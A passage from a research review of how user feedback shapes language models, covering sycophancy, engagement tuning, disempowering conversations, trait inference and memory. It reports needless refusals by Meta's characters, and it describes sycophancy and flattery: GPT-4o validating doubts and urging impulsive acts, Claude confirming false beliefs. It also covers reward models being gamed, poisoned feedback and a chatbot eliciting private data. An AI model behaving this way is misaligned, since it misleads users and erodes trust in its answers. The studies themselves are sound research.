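| Praise and criticism (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
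| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Old answers rewritten to address the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on answers that addressed the complaint helped most on the short questions, but on the longer requests it did worse than training on answers written from scratch. Answers to random prompts also helped, so much of the gain seems to have come from imitating a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is a disadvantage when the request is clear. The automatic detector that labelled the feedback was also unreliable. On fully annotated conversations, it found 36 per cent of the feedback, and 61 per cent of what it flagged was feedback.

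Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but that LLM judges fail to notice the improvement. They planted errors in good answers, then had Gemini 3 Flash revise each answer with and without feedback from a simulated user. Gemini fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 77.9 and 42.7 per cent. The researchers then asked a stronger judge to compare the two revisions in cases where Gemini had fixed the error only with feedback. The judge preferred the corrected revision just 54.6 per cent of the time.

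On real conversations, Gemini's revisions addressed 89 per cent of complaints with feedback and 70 per cent without it. This is weaker evidence, because a model that has read a complaint will naturally address it more often, and human checkers agreed only slightly with the automatic verdicts (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The experiment also tested revisions, not training, so it doesn't show that the models in Liu and colleagues' study had improved in ways the judge missed.

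Mined feedback may also be hard to learn from because many complaints reflect only one user's preferences. In the real conversations, an automatic check found that only 47.9 per cent of the complaints should apply to everyone who asked the same question. If one user wants a vegan version of a pasta recipe, a model that learned from that request would start giving vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

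A newer method has had more success with real conversations. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model what the user wrote next and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the original answer:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is one token of the answer, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the tokens before it. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely when the model is given the complaint. If a token's probability falls from 40 to 10 per cent, its score is ln(0.25), or about −1.4, and training then makes that token less likely even without the complaint.

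The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback*'s collection. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test judged by an LLM, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and the model also improved on tests of knowledge and instruction following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard technical questions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from training on real conversations, but it used a fixed collection rather than users' conversations with the newly trained model.

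Kleine Buening and colleagues' method could encourage sycophancy, which none of their benchmarks measures. If the bakery owner had been given the correct answer, 14.9 per cent, and replied that it must be 20, a model that read this objection might assign a higher probability to 20, and training would then reinforce the mistake. Other users might mislead a model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information to everyone who uses a model.

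### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to reward correct answers. When Wen and colleagues did this, correctness improved and the trained model's wrong answers misled people far less often. But establishing which answers were correct required three to five people per question, with no time limit, and an average of 34 tests per programming problem.

If correct answers aren't available, developers can give the reward model more of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did this in their full-text version, where each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. That is little computing for a large company, but it limited the academic team to one run at a time.

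Another approach is to ask for approval later. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see a simulation of what happens after the user takes the assistant's advice, and then rate the advice. The loan applicant, for example, might see a bank officer question the 20 per cent figure. In three simulated consultancy tasks and experiments with people, this led to better outcomes for users than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction remained high. The method needs a simulator that predicts consequences well enough. If the simulation didn't reveal that the growth rate was wrong, the applicant would still approve. The researchers also expect that a simple simulation won't be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

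More time might help evaluators, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit. The people whose judgements trained their second reward model had no time limit, and false positives still rose, but this is weak evidence about the value of time because that reward model couldn't check the text. AI systems that criticise answers or debate them could also help evaluators, but according to Wen and colleagues, few studies have tested such help on subtle, misleading errors.

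### What small models and simulated users leave open

The experiments with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings show what training could do if some users reward harm, but not how many such users a real product has. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users liked, and they acknowledge that the setting with risky advice was unrealistic. *UserRL* (2025) found that models trained with simulated users also did well with real people in some evaluations. But a simulator good enough for practising a task may still misrepresent which users would reward bad advice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports some evidence from a real product, where models trained to predict thumbs-up clicks came to favour flattery.

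It is also unclear whether larger models would behave better or worse. They may be better at identifying users who will reward harm, but they are also right more often, which gives them an honest way to win approval. Williams and colleagues tried to train over longer conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to show whether manipulation builds up gradually.

Researchers could answer some of these questions in a trial with consenting users and low-stakes tasks, such as recipes or spreadsheet formulas. They could train one copy of a current model on ratings users gave immediately and another on ratings users gave after trying the result, then compare how often each copy was right and how often users noticed when it was wrong.

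## Records from deployed products

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published an account of how users' reactions affected a public product, or of what those reactions failed to reveal. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered people. Meta tuned chatbot characters over many months to keep people talking. Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or decisions. Unlike many of the training experiments, these records concern real users, but each company chose what to measure and publish. All three used thumbs ratings, so it matters which users give them.

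### Who leaves a thumb

*Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chatbots, surveyed 526 people. Of these, 400 said they had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, and 152 of those 400 had also written a comment. Of the 78 people who explained why they had not given feedback, 27 hadn't known they could.

Nam and colleagues studied 372 Google developers, who rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns in nine weeks, in about 2 per cent of their conversations. That is roughly half a rating per developer, or three a year at the same pace. This is consistent with the survey, because most people can have rated an answer at some time even if they leave nearly all answers unrated.

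The rate also depends on why people use the product. Meta put a research chatbot on a public website in 2022 and advertised it a little. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), visitors rated 6.6 per cent of the turns from the smaller of its two models and 7.0 per cent from the larger, with slightly more likes than dislikes for both. This is more than ten times the rate at Google, perhaps because the visitors had come to try out a chatbot, while the developers at Google were trying to finish their work. Crowdworkers who judged rated turns from the smaller model agreed with 70 per cent of the likes and 79 per cent of the dislikes.

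None of these studies compares people who rate with people who don't, so the evidence that they differ is indirect. In the Google data, 32 of the roughly 200 rated turns (about 16 per cent) also came with a clearly positive or negative message from the developer. That is twice the share for all turns, which fits the suspicion that people rate the answers they feel strongly about. Unhappy users may also stop rating because they stop using the product. Developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (the correlation between sentiment and returning was 0.15). If that pattern is general, a product's later ratings come increasingly from people who liked it enough to stay.

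### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update combined many small changes to training, which the company had tested separately. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals affect what the model learns.

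The April update added a reward based on thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs-based reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

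The RLHF formula from the theory section shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users half of the time before training, and the primary reward scores a correction 0.3 points higher than agreement. With β = 0.1, the trained model agrees in only 5 per cent of cases. Now suppose that developers are considering three changes, each of which moves the scores 0.12 points in favour of agreement:

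| Changes included | Advantage of a correction | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| One | 0.18 | 14% |
| Two | 0.06 | 35% |
| All three | −0.06 | 65% |

A team that tests each change separately never sees agreement rise above 14 per cent, and without a test for sycophancy it doesn't see any rise.

OpenAI had no such test in its launch process. The new model generally did well on automatic tests, and the safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. The small number of users in it seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to get good ratings whether or not its answers had become more useful.

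For the remaining check, experienced staff talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive numbers, and it went ahead with the launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter.

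OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over that weekend. The company doesn't explain why user reactions revealed a problem after the launch but not during the A/B test. One possible reason is that the test measured average approval, which can rise even if some people strongly dislike the change or receive dangerous encouragement. After the launch, many more people were using the model, and they could compare their experiences in public.

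Neither statement includes the A/B test results, the weight of the new reward, or any measurement of how often the model was sycophantic before and after. OpenAI also didn't report training versions of the model with one change left out of each, which would have shown how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode is strong evidence that a model can do well on a company's approval measures and still behave in ways the company considers harmful. It is weaker evidence that thumbs ratings were the cause, although a thumbs-based reward had similar effects in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users.

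In May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to stop a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. Volunteers may be more tolerant or more observant than ordinary users, so their judgements would have their own biases.

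In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This may not reduce flattery that people continue to enjoy, as participants did in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

### Fifteen versions tuned for engagement

Meta's record covers a longer period and gives more figures. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and chat with them, often for entertainment or companionship. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was engagement, not satisfaction or benefit to users.

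Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10 per cent of traffic on each side. It used two measures. Meta defines them for general "units" and "periods", but its appendix mentions daily participation and total messages sent, so they can be read as

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{days on which user } i \text{ engaged}}{\text{days in the test}}$$

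$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{total engagement of all users}}{\text{number of users who engaged at all}}$$

Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters, and depth measures how much they use them if they use them at all. Suppose the average user of the old version chats on two days a week, and those who chat send 50 messages. An 8.8 per cent rise in breadth and an 11.2 per cent rise in depth would bring these figures to about 2.2 days and 56 messages.

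Depth can fall even if no existing user sends fewer messages. If 100 people send 50 messages each, and a new version attracts ten more people who send ten each, depth drops from 50 to about 46. A company that looked only at depth would see this as a failure.

To improve these measures, Meta paid trained annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, and trained reward models on their choices. It used the reward models to train and test each new chat model. In the test, the old and new models answer the same prompts, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the new model's reply gets the higher score. The table shows the win rate for prompts from real users and from internal testers, alongside the A/B test results.

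| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

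Meta reports that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. That is true of each measure separately, but only six versions improved on both.

V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst engagement result apart from V8's small drop in breadth. Its effect on breadth was close to zero (95 per cent confidence interval −0.4 to 0.5 per cent), and depth fell (−5.6 to −0.2). V14 raised both breadth (6.5 to 11.2) and depth (7.4 to 15.2).

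Meta attributes V12's failure to overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited set of judgements, so it is most reliable on replies similar to those the annotators saw. Reinforcement learning searches for replies with high scores, and some of these score highly only because the reward model overrates them. On internal traffic, V12 won 43.7 per cent of comparisons, which suggests that its apparent improvement did not carry over to other conversations.

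After V12, Meta set a ceiling of 65 per cent on the win rate, with 60 per cent as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. A simple calculation suggests why a very high win rate is suspicious. Suppose the reward model agrees with annotators in a share a of comparisons, and its mistakes favour the old and new models equally. If people prefer the new reply in a share h of comparisons, the win rate is

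$$w = a\,h + (1 - a)(1 - h)$$

In Meta's tests on ready-made conversations, the reward models agreed with annotators at most about 75 per cent of the time. If mistakes at that accuracy favoured neither reply, a win rate of 65 per cent would mean that people preferred the new reply 80 per cent of the time, and a win rate of 70.7 per cent would mean 91 per cent. Before the launch, people had preferred each new version to the previous one in only 50 to 53 per cent of comparisons. Unless V12 was a far bigger improvement than any earlier version, the reward model's mistakes must have favoured it.

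The 65 per cent ceiling has less support than the warning about gaps. *CharacterFlywheel* says that V13 to V15 stayed within the ceiling, but its detailed results put V14 at 68.1 per cent, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth. V11 also exceeded 65 per cent, before the rule existed, and did well. Among the seven versions other than V12, those with higher win rates on user traffic generally had larger gains in breadth (rank correlation 0.93). V12 stands out for its gap of 27 points between user and internal traffic, compared with 11 for V14 and 3 for V11. However, any threshold is partly a guess because only one version clearly failed.

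### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions largely matched the main reward model's judgements about which versions were better. But Meta found four biases that made the predictions unsafe to use as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

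The timing of feedback favours long answers over clarifying questions. Someone who asks a character for help planning a party may leave its question about the number of guests unrated, then give the finished plan a thumbs-up. The predictor learns to score plans higher than questions, even if the plan depended on the question. A model trained on the predictor's scores would tend to guess such details instead of asking for them.

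People also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where compliments, thanks and good wishes are common. The predictor then links the thumbs-up to "have a good night" and similar pleasantries, although the user may have been rating the whole conversation. Meta compares the resulting preference for flattery to the problem with GPT-4o.

Another bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. Suppose that 90 per cent of ratings in role-play and 60 per cent of ratings for images are positive. A predictor can then be fairly accurate from the kind of conversation alone, and may score a dull romantic reply above an excellent image.

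The last bias is carry-over from earlier turns. If a user has been cheerful for ten messages, the predictor forecasts a thumbs-up for the eleventh reply almost regardless of its content. The estimator ASAP similarly missed failures that GPT-4 had written into the end of otherwise good dialogues.

Meta therefore used the two predictions only as extra scores when it picked training examples through rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several replies to a prompt, and developers train on the best one if its score is high enough. If a model writes a certain kind of flattering reply once in 1,000 attempts, choosing the best of eight can raise its share of the chosen replies to at most about 0.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning can keep rewarding that kind of reply until it dominates. But the increases from rejection sampling can accumulate when developers repeat the selection for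 every version, so the method slows the effect of a biased signal without removing the bias.

Correcting the reward isn't always enough either. In one experiment, Meta removed all emoji from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour replies with emoji. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of training. Meta attributes this to the chat model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

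Engagement figures can improve for reasons users would welcome. V14 needlessly refused 14.9 per cent of user requests in Meta's tests, down from 19.3 per cent for V13, and people may have chatted more because the characters refused less. Other gains had little to do with the quality of conversation. Adding image generation in V9 raised breadth by about 1.7 per cent on its own, as much as the whole version gained.

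Meta published no measure of satisfaction, wellbeing or regret, so it is unknown whether people were better off. V13 raised depth by 19.4 per cent and breadth by only 2.1 per cent, so people who used the characters used them much more but came back only slightly more often. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that could mean the conversations were better or harder to leave. The main qualities Meta tracked in replies included positive sentiment and the absence of preaching, but not sycophancy. Less preaching could mean that a character was better company or only that it disagreed with people less.

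### Conversations that might mislead the user

Anthropic's researchers looked for harm directly. *Who's in Charge?* calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each kind of harm:

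| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a user's belief that relatives and officials are conspiring against them |
| Value judgement distortion | The user repeatedly asks who is in the right and accepts the assistant's moral verdicts over their own |
| Action distortion | The user asks what to write to a romantic interest, sends the reply word for word, and returns for the next instruction |

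The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first screened out conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical work, or involved malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. Language models then grouped and summarised the results so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

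Reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe kinds, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for the other two were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent in conversations about health or society, and below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

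Most often, the user proposed the false belief and asked for confirmation, the assistant agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. The assistant seldom invented the belief. In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the problem usually got worse as they went on.

Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720 in this sample), and signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values appeared in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who act on bad advice may never notice, or may not return to the same conversation to say so.

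Classifier errors could also push the estimates up. Wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the figure for severe reality distortion potential. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. But on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all those that humans had not rated severe. The study is more convincing about which topics carry more risk than about exact rates, as the researchers also caution.

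### Approval before and after regret

To find out how users rated such conversations, the researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations with thumbs ratings from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across topics, so people being more generous when they discuss personal matters does not fully explain it.

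Ratings varied more among conversations with signs of actual harm. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still had an above-average share of thumbs-up. The share was well below average in conversations where users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

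The study compares different conversations and doesn't follow the same people over time, so it can't show that users approved at first and disapproved once they had seen the result. The low ratings are also partly a product of the method, because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify harmful actions, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more informative. It fits the idea that approval falls only when users notice the harm, since most of those who had acted on a false belief continued to believe it.

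The comparison also can't show that users preferred the risky answers, because nobody saw an alternative. People who feel vindicated in a quarrel may rate more often than equally satisfied people who got balanced advice.

Changes in who rates conversations could also explain why moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to either model. One possible explanation they give is that people have fewer basic failures to complain about as models improve. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about failed tasks, eliminating 300 of those complaints would raise the risky share from 2 per cent to 2.9 per cent, even with the same number of risky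 conversations.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether one of their own reward models would encourage such behaviour. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sonnet wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, which were chosen because they tended to draw out risky answers. As the reward model chose from more of these replies, the share of risky answers did not change substantially. Judging by raw thumbs ratings, one might have expected a rise, so a broader training signal seems to have offset some of the pull towards risky answers, though it did not reliably penalise them.

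In one example, it is hard to say which reply the reward model should have scored higher. A tired user who has not eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The first reply orders them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The second also suggests eating first, but adds that the user knows their situation better and asks what sounds doable. The reward model gave the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap would correspond to a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the first.

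The researchers' grader classed the first reply as disempowering, although both replies give the same sensible advice and the user had asked not to have to choose. The researchers acknowledge that the grader sometimes classed identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "you know best". For someone who needs lunch, the direct answer may well be more useful. For someone who asks the assistant to settle every such question, the harm would appear only over many conversations, and the study examined each conversation separately.

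## How systems infer who the user is, and how accurately

An assistant can't tell from one message whether someone only wants a suggestion for lunch or wants it to make all their decisions. Developers can learn more about the user in three ways. They can prompt a language model to guess traits from what the person has written, look for signs of those traits in the model's internal activations, or have the system save facts from past conversations as memory.

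### Guessing traits from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested the prompting method on 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The researchers put each user's comments into a fixed prompt that asked for the model's three best guesses about eight attributes, with its reasoning. The method needs no special training. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for "a hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

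GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5 per cent of labels, and one of its three guesses was correct for 95.2 per cent. The table shows the results by attribute and the share of users with a label the researchers were fairly sure of.

| Attribute | Users with a label | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 54% | 97.8% |
| Location | 45% | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 32% | 91.5% |
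| Age | 23% | 78.3% |
| Education | 22% | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 14% | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 8% | 92.7% |
| Income | 8% | 62.5% |

The test includes only about a quarter of all possible labels (1,066 of 4,160), because most users had not revealed most attributes clearly enough for a human reader to label them. If a company guessed all eight attributes for every user, its guesses would probably be wrong much more often than those in the test.

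The labels were also the researchers' judgements. The researchers read the comments, could see which forums the comments came from, and searched the web in difficult cases, but they didn't ask the users. The 85.5 per cent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers. If both took a fondness for cars as a sign that the writer was a man, the test would count the guess as correct even if the writer was a woman.

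Removing names and places from the text gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool deleted every location, date, number and name it detected, GPT-4 still got about 55 per cent of locations right. Across the five attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 43.9 per cent where the user had stated the fact outright, but only from 77.9 to 64.2 per cent where a reader had to infer it. The tool left local expressions and other indirect clues in the text.

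These models are now old, and larger models did better in the study (51 per cent for the smallest version of Llama 2 and 66 per cent for the largest), so current ones may well extract more from the same comments. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steered conversations to find out where its users lived and their age and sex. It was right 59.2 per cent of the time, although the simulated users had been told not to reveal these facts.

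### Reading a trait inside the model

A model may also represent a user's traits internally without mentioning them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input.

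To train a probe, researchers need conversations with users whose attributes are known. Chen and colleagues had language models write 13,900 of them, telling the models, for example, to make the user male and ensure that the conversation reflected this.

Suppose they want to know whether the model represents the bakery owner as having been to college. After the owner's last message, they add the start of a reply: "I think the education of this user is". As the model processes this text, each of its layers represents the last token as a list of 5,120 numbers, x. The probe has its own list of 5,120 weights, θ. It multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

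$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

With three numbers instead of 5,120, x might be (1.2, −0.5, 2.0) and θ might be (0.8, 0.4, 0.6). Multiplying each number in x by the matching weight in θ and adding the results gives 0.96 − 0.20 + 1.20 = 1.96, which corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the weights until the probability is high for the invented users who went to college and low for the others.

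On conversations not used in training, the best probes were 94 per cent accurate for gender and 96 to 98 per cent for the other traits. This shows that the activations contain information about the trait, but not that this information affects the answers. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues changed the activations, much as Kirk and colleagues did to make a model warmer or colder. In the small example, moving x three units opposite to θ lowers the probability of college from 88 to 22 per cent.

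For this test, they used a second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's own message, because these changed the answers more effectively. The model answered 30 questions for each trait under opposite settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the trait. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

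The test shows that these directions in the activations can control the answers. But the researchers shifted ten layers at once by a fixed amount. An ordinary conversation may shift them less, so the model's own guesses about the user could have a smaller effect.

### What people made of the model's guesses

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed users the model's current guesses next to the chat and let them change each one. Nineteen people tried it while planning a trip, an outfit and an exercise routine. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average.

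That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a dashboard that called everyone an adult woman with a college education would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. All 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and probably all were between 18 and 64, which the probes treat as a single age group. The probes were trained on invented users whose conversations were supposed to reflect their traits, but real people don't always write like typical members of their group. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were also less accurate for women (58.6 per cent) than for men (70.4 per cent).

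A model's inference about a user can be wrong and still accurately reflect how the model is treating them. One man received suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the model shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman was sad that the settings that produced a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

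Participants strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0), although five called the guesses uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had guessed who they were. Relying on that link could mislead them, because a model that guesses someone's age correctly may still give them a wrong growth rate.

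### What ChatGPT remembers

Unlike a probe, which reads one moment in one conversation, memory carries information into later conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, this list depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip, and went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on past chats without needing a request. A more capable version, released in June 2026, can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

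OpenAI tests whether memory carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. A system could pass all three tests by using a fact the user would rather it had forgotten.

Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has remembered, correct or dismiss details, and say which topics it should bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes another feature, memory sources, that shows which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer and lets the user edit or delete it. The summary gives only the highlights, so a user who finds no mistakes in it can't be sure that the rest of what ChatGPT has remembered is correct.

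### Audits of saved memories

Two studies have examined memories in chat histories that ChatGPT users exported and donated. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, 65 of whom had saved memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) covered 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, all of whom had memories. Both studies examined the older list of saved facts, so their results may not apply to the 2026 system.

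| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Memories | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Saved without a detected request | 96% | 95% |
| Related to health | About 4% | 41%, or 16% by a narrower count |

Both teams searched the user's message for words such as "remember" or "save", and counted a memory as the system's decision if they found none. If a user wrote "I'm vegetarian" and ChatGPT saved it, the memory would count as the system's decision even though the user had stated the fact. The figures of 95 and 96 per cent therefore show who decided to save a memory, not how much ChatGPT inferred.

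Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's earlier messages and memories to find its source. GPT-4o classified 77 per cent of the memories as repeating or paraphrasing that earlier material, 14 per cent as logical inferences from it, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the person may have been making a playlist for someone else.

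The researchers also report that 84 per cent of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure seems to be the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. A long history contains most common words whether or not it supports the memory. The history also included earlier memories, so one wrong memory could count as support for the next. The figure was 47 per cent when the researchers compared memories only with the message that triggered them.

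Even a memory based closely on the user's words can be false. If the bakery owner writes "I need a cake recipe for coeliac disease" on behalf of a customer, ChatGPT might save a memory that the owner has the disease.

According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information such as health details unless the user asked. But 35 per cent of their participants had health information saved in ChatGPT's memory. That figure is approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74 per cent of the time.

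Zaman and Hoque's much higher figure for health, 41 per cent of memories, depends on a broad definition. Most of these memories contained an age, gender or occupation that their classifier had linked to a health question. Without those memories, the share is about 16 per cent. The classifier's risk scores also fit poorly with its health labels. It labelled 2,899 memories as health disclosures but gave only 1,291 of all memories a score above "no risk", so it scored at least 1,608 health disclosures as "no risk".

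Zaman and Hoque's classifier put about 3.6 per cent of both conversations and memories in its two highest risk groups, so their figures don't support their claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health information. Their concern about how long information lasts is better founded. In one example, which they altered to protect the user, ChatGPT recorded that someone "experiences a persistent dry cough". The cough may have gone within a week, but the saved memory could still affect answers months later.

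### Predicting a user's age

ChatGPT also infers the user's age. Panzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, and the age of the account. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, it can move them to ChatGPT for Teens, even if they gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up. This version limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play.

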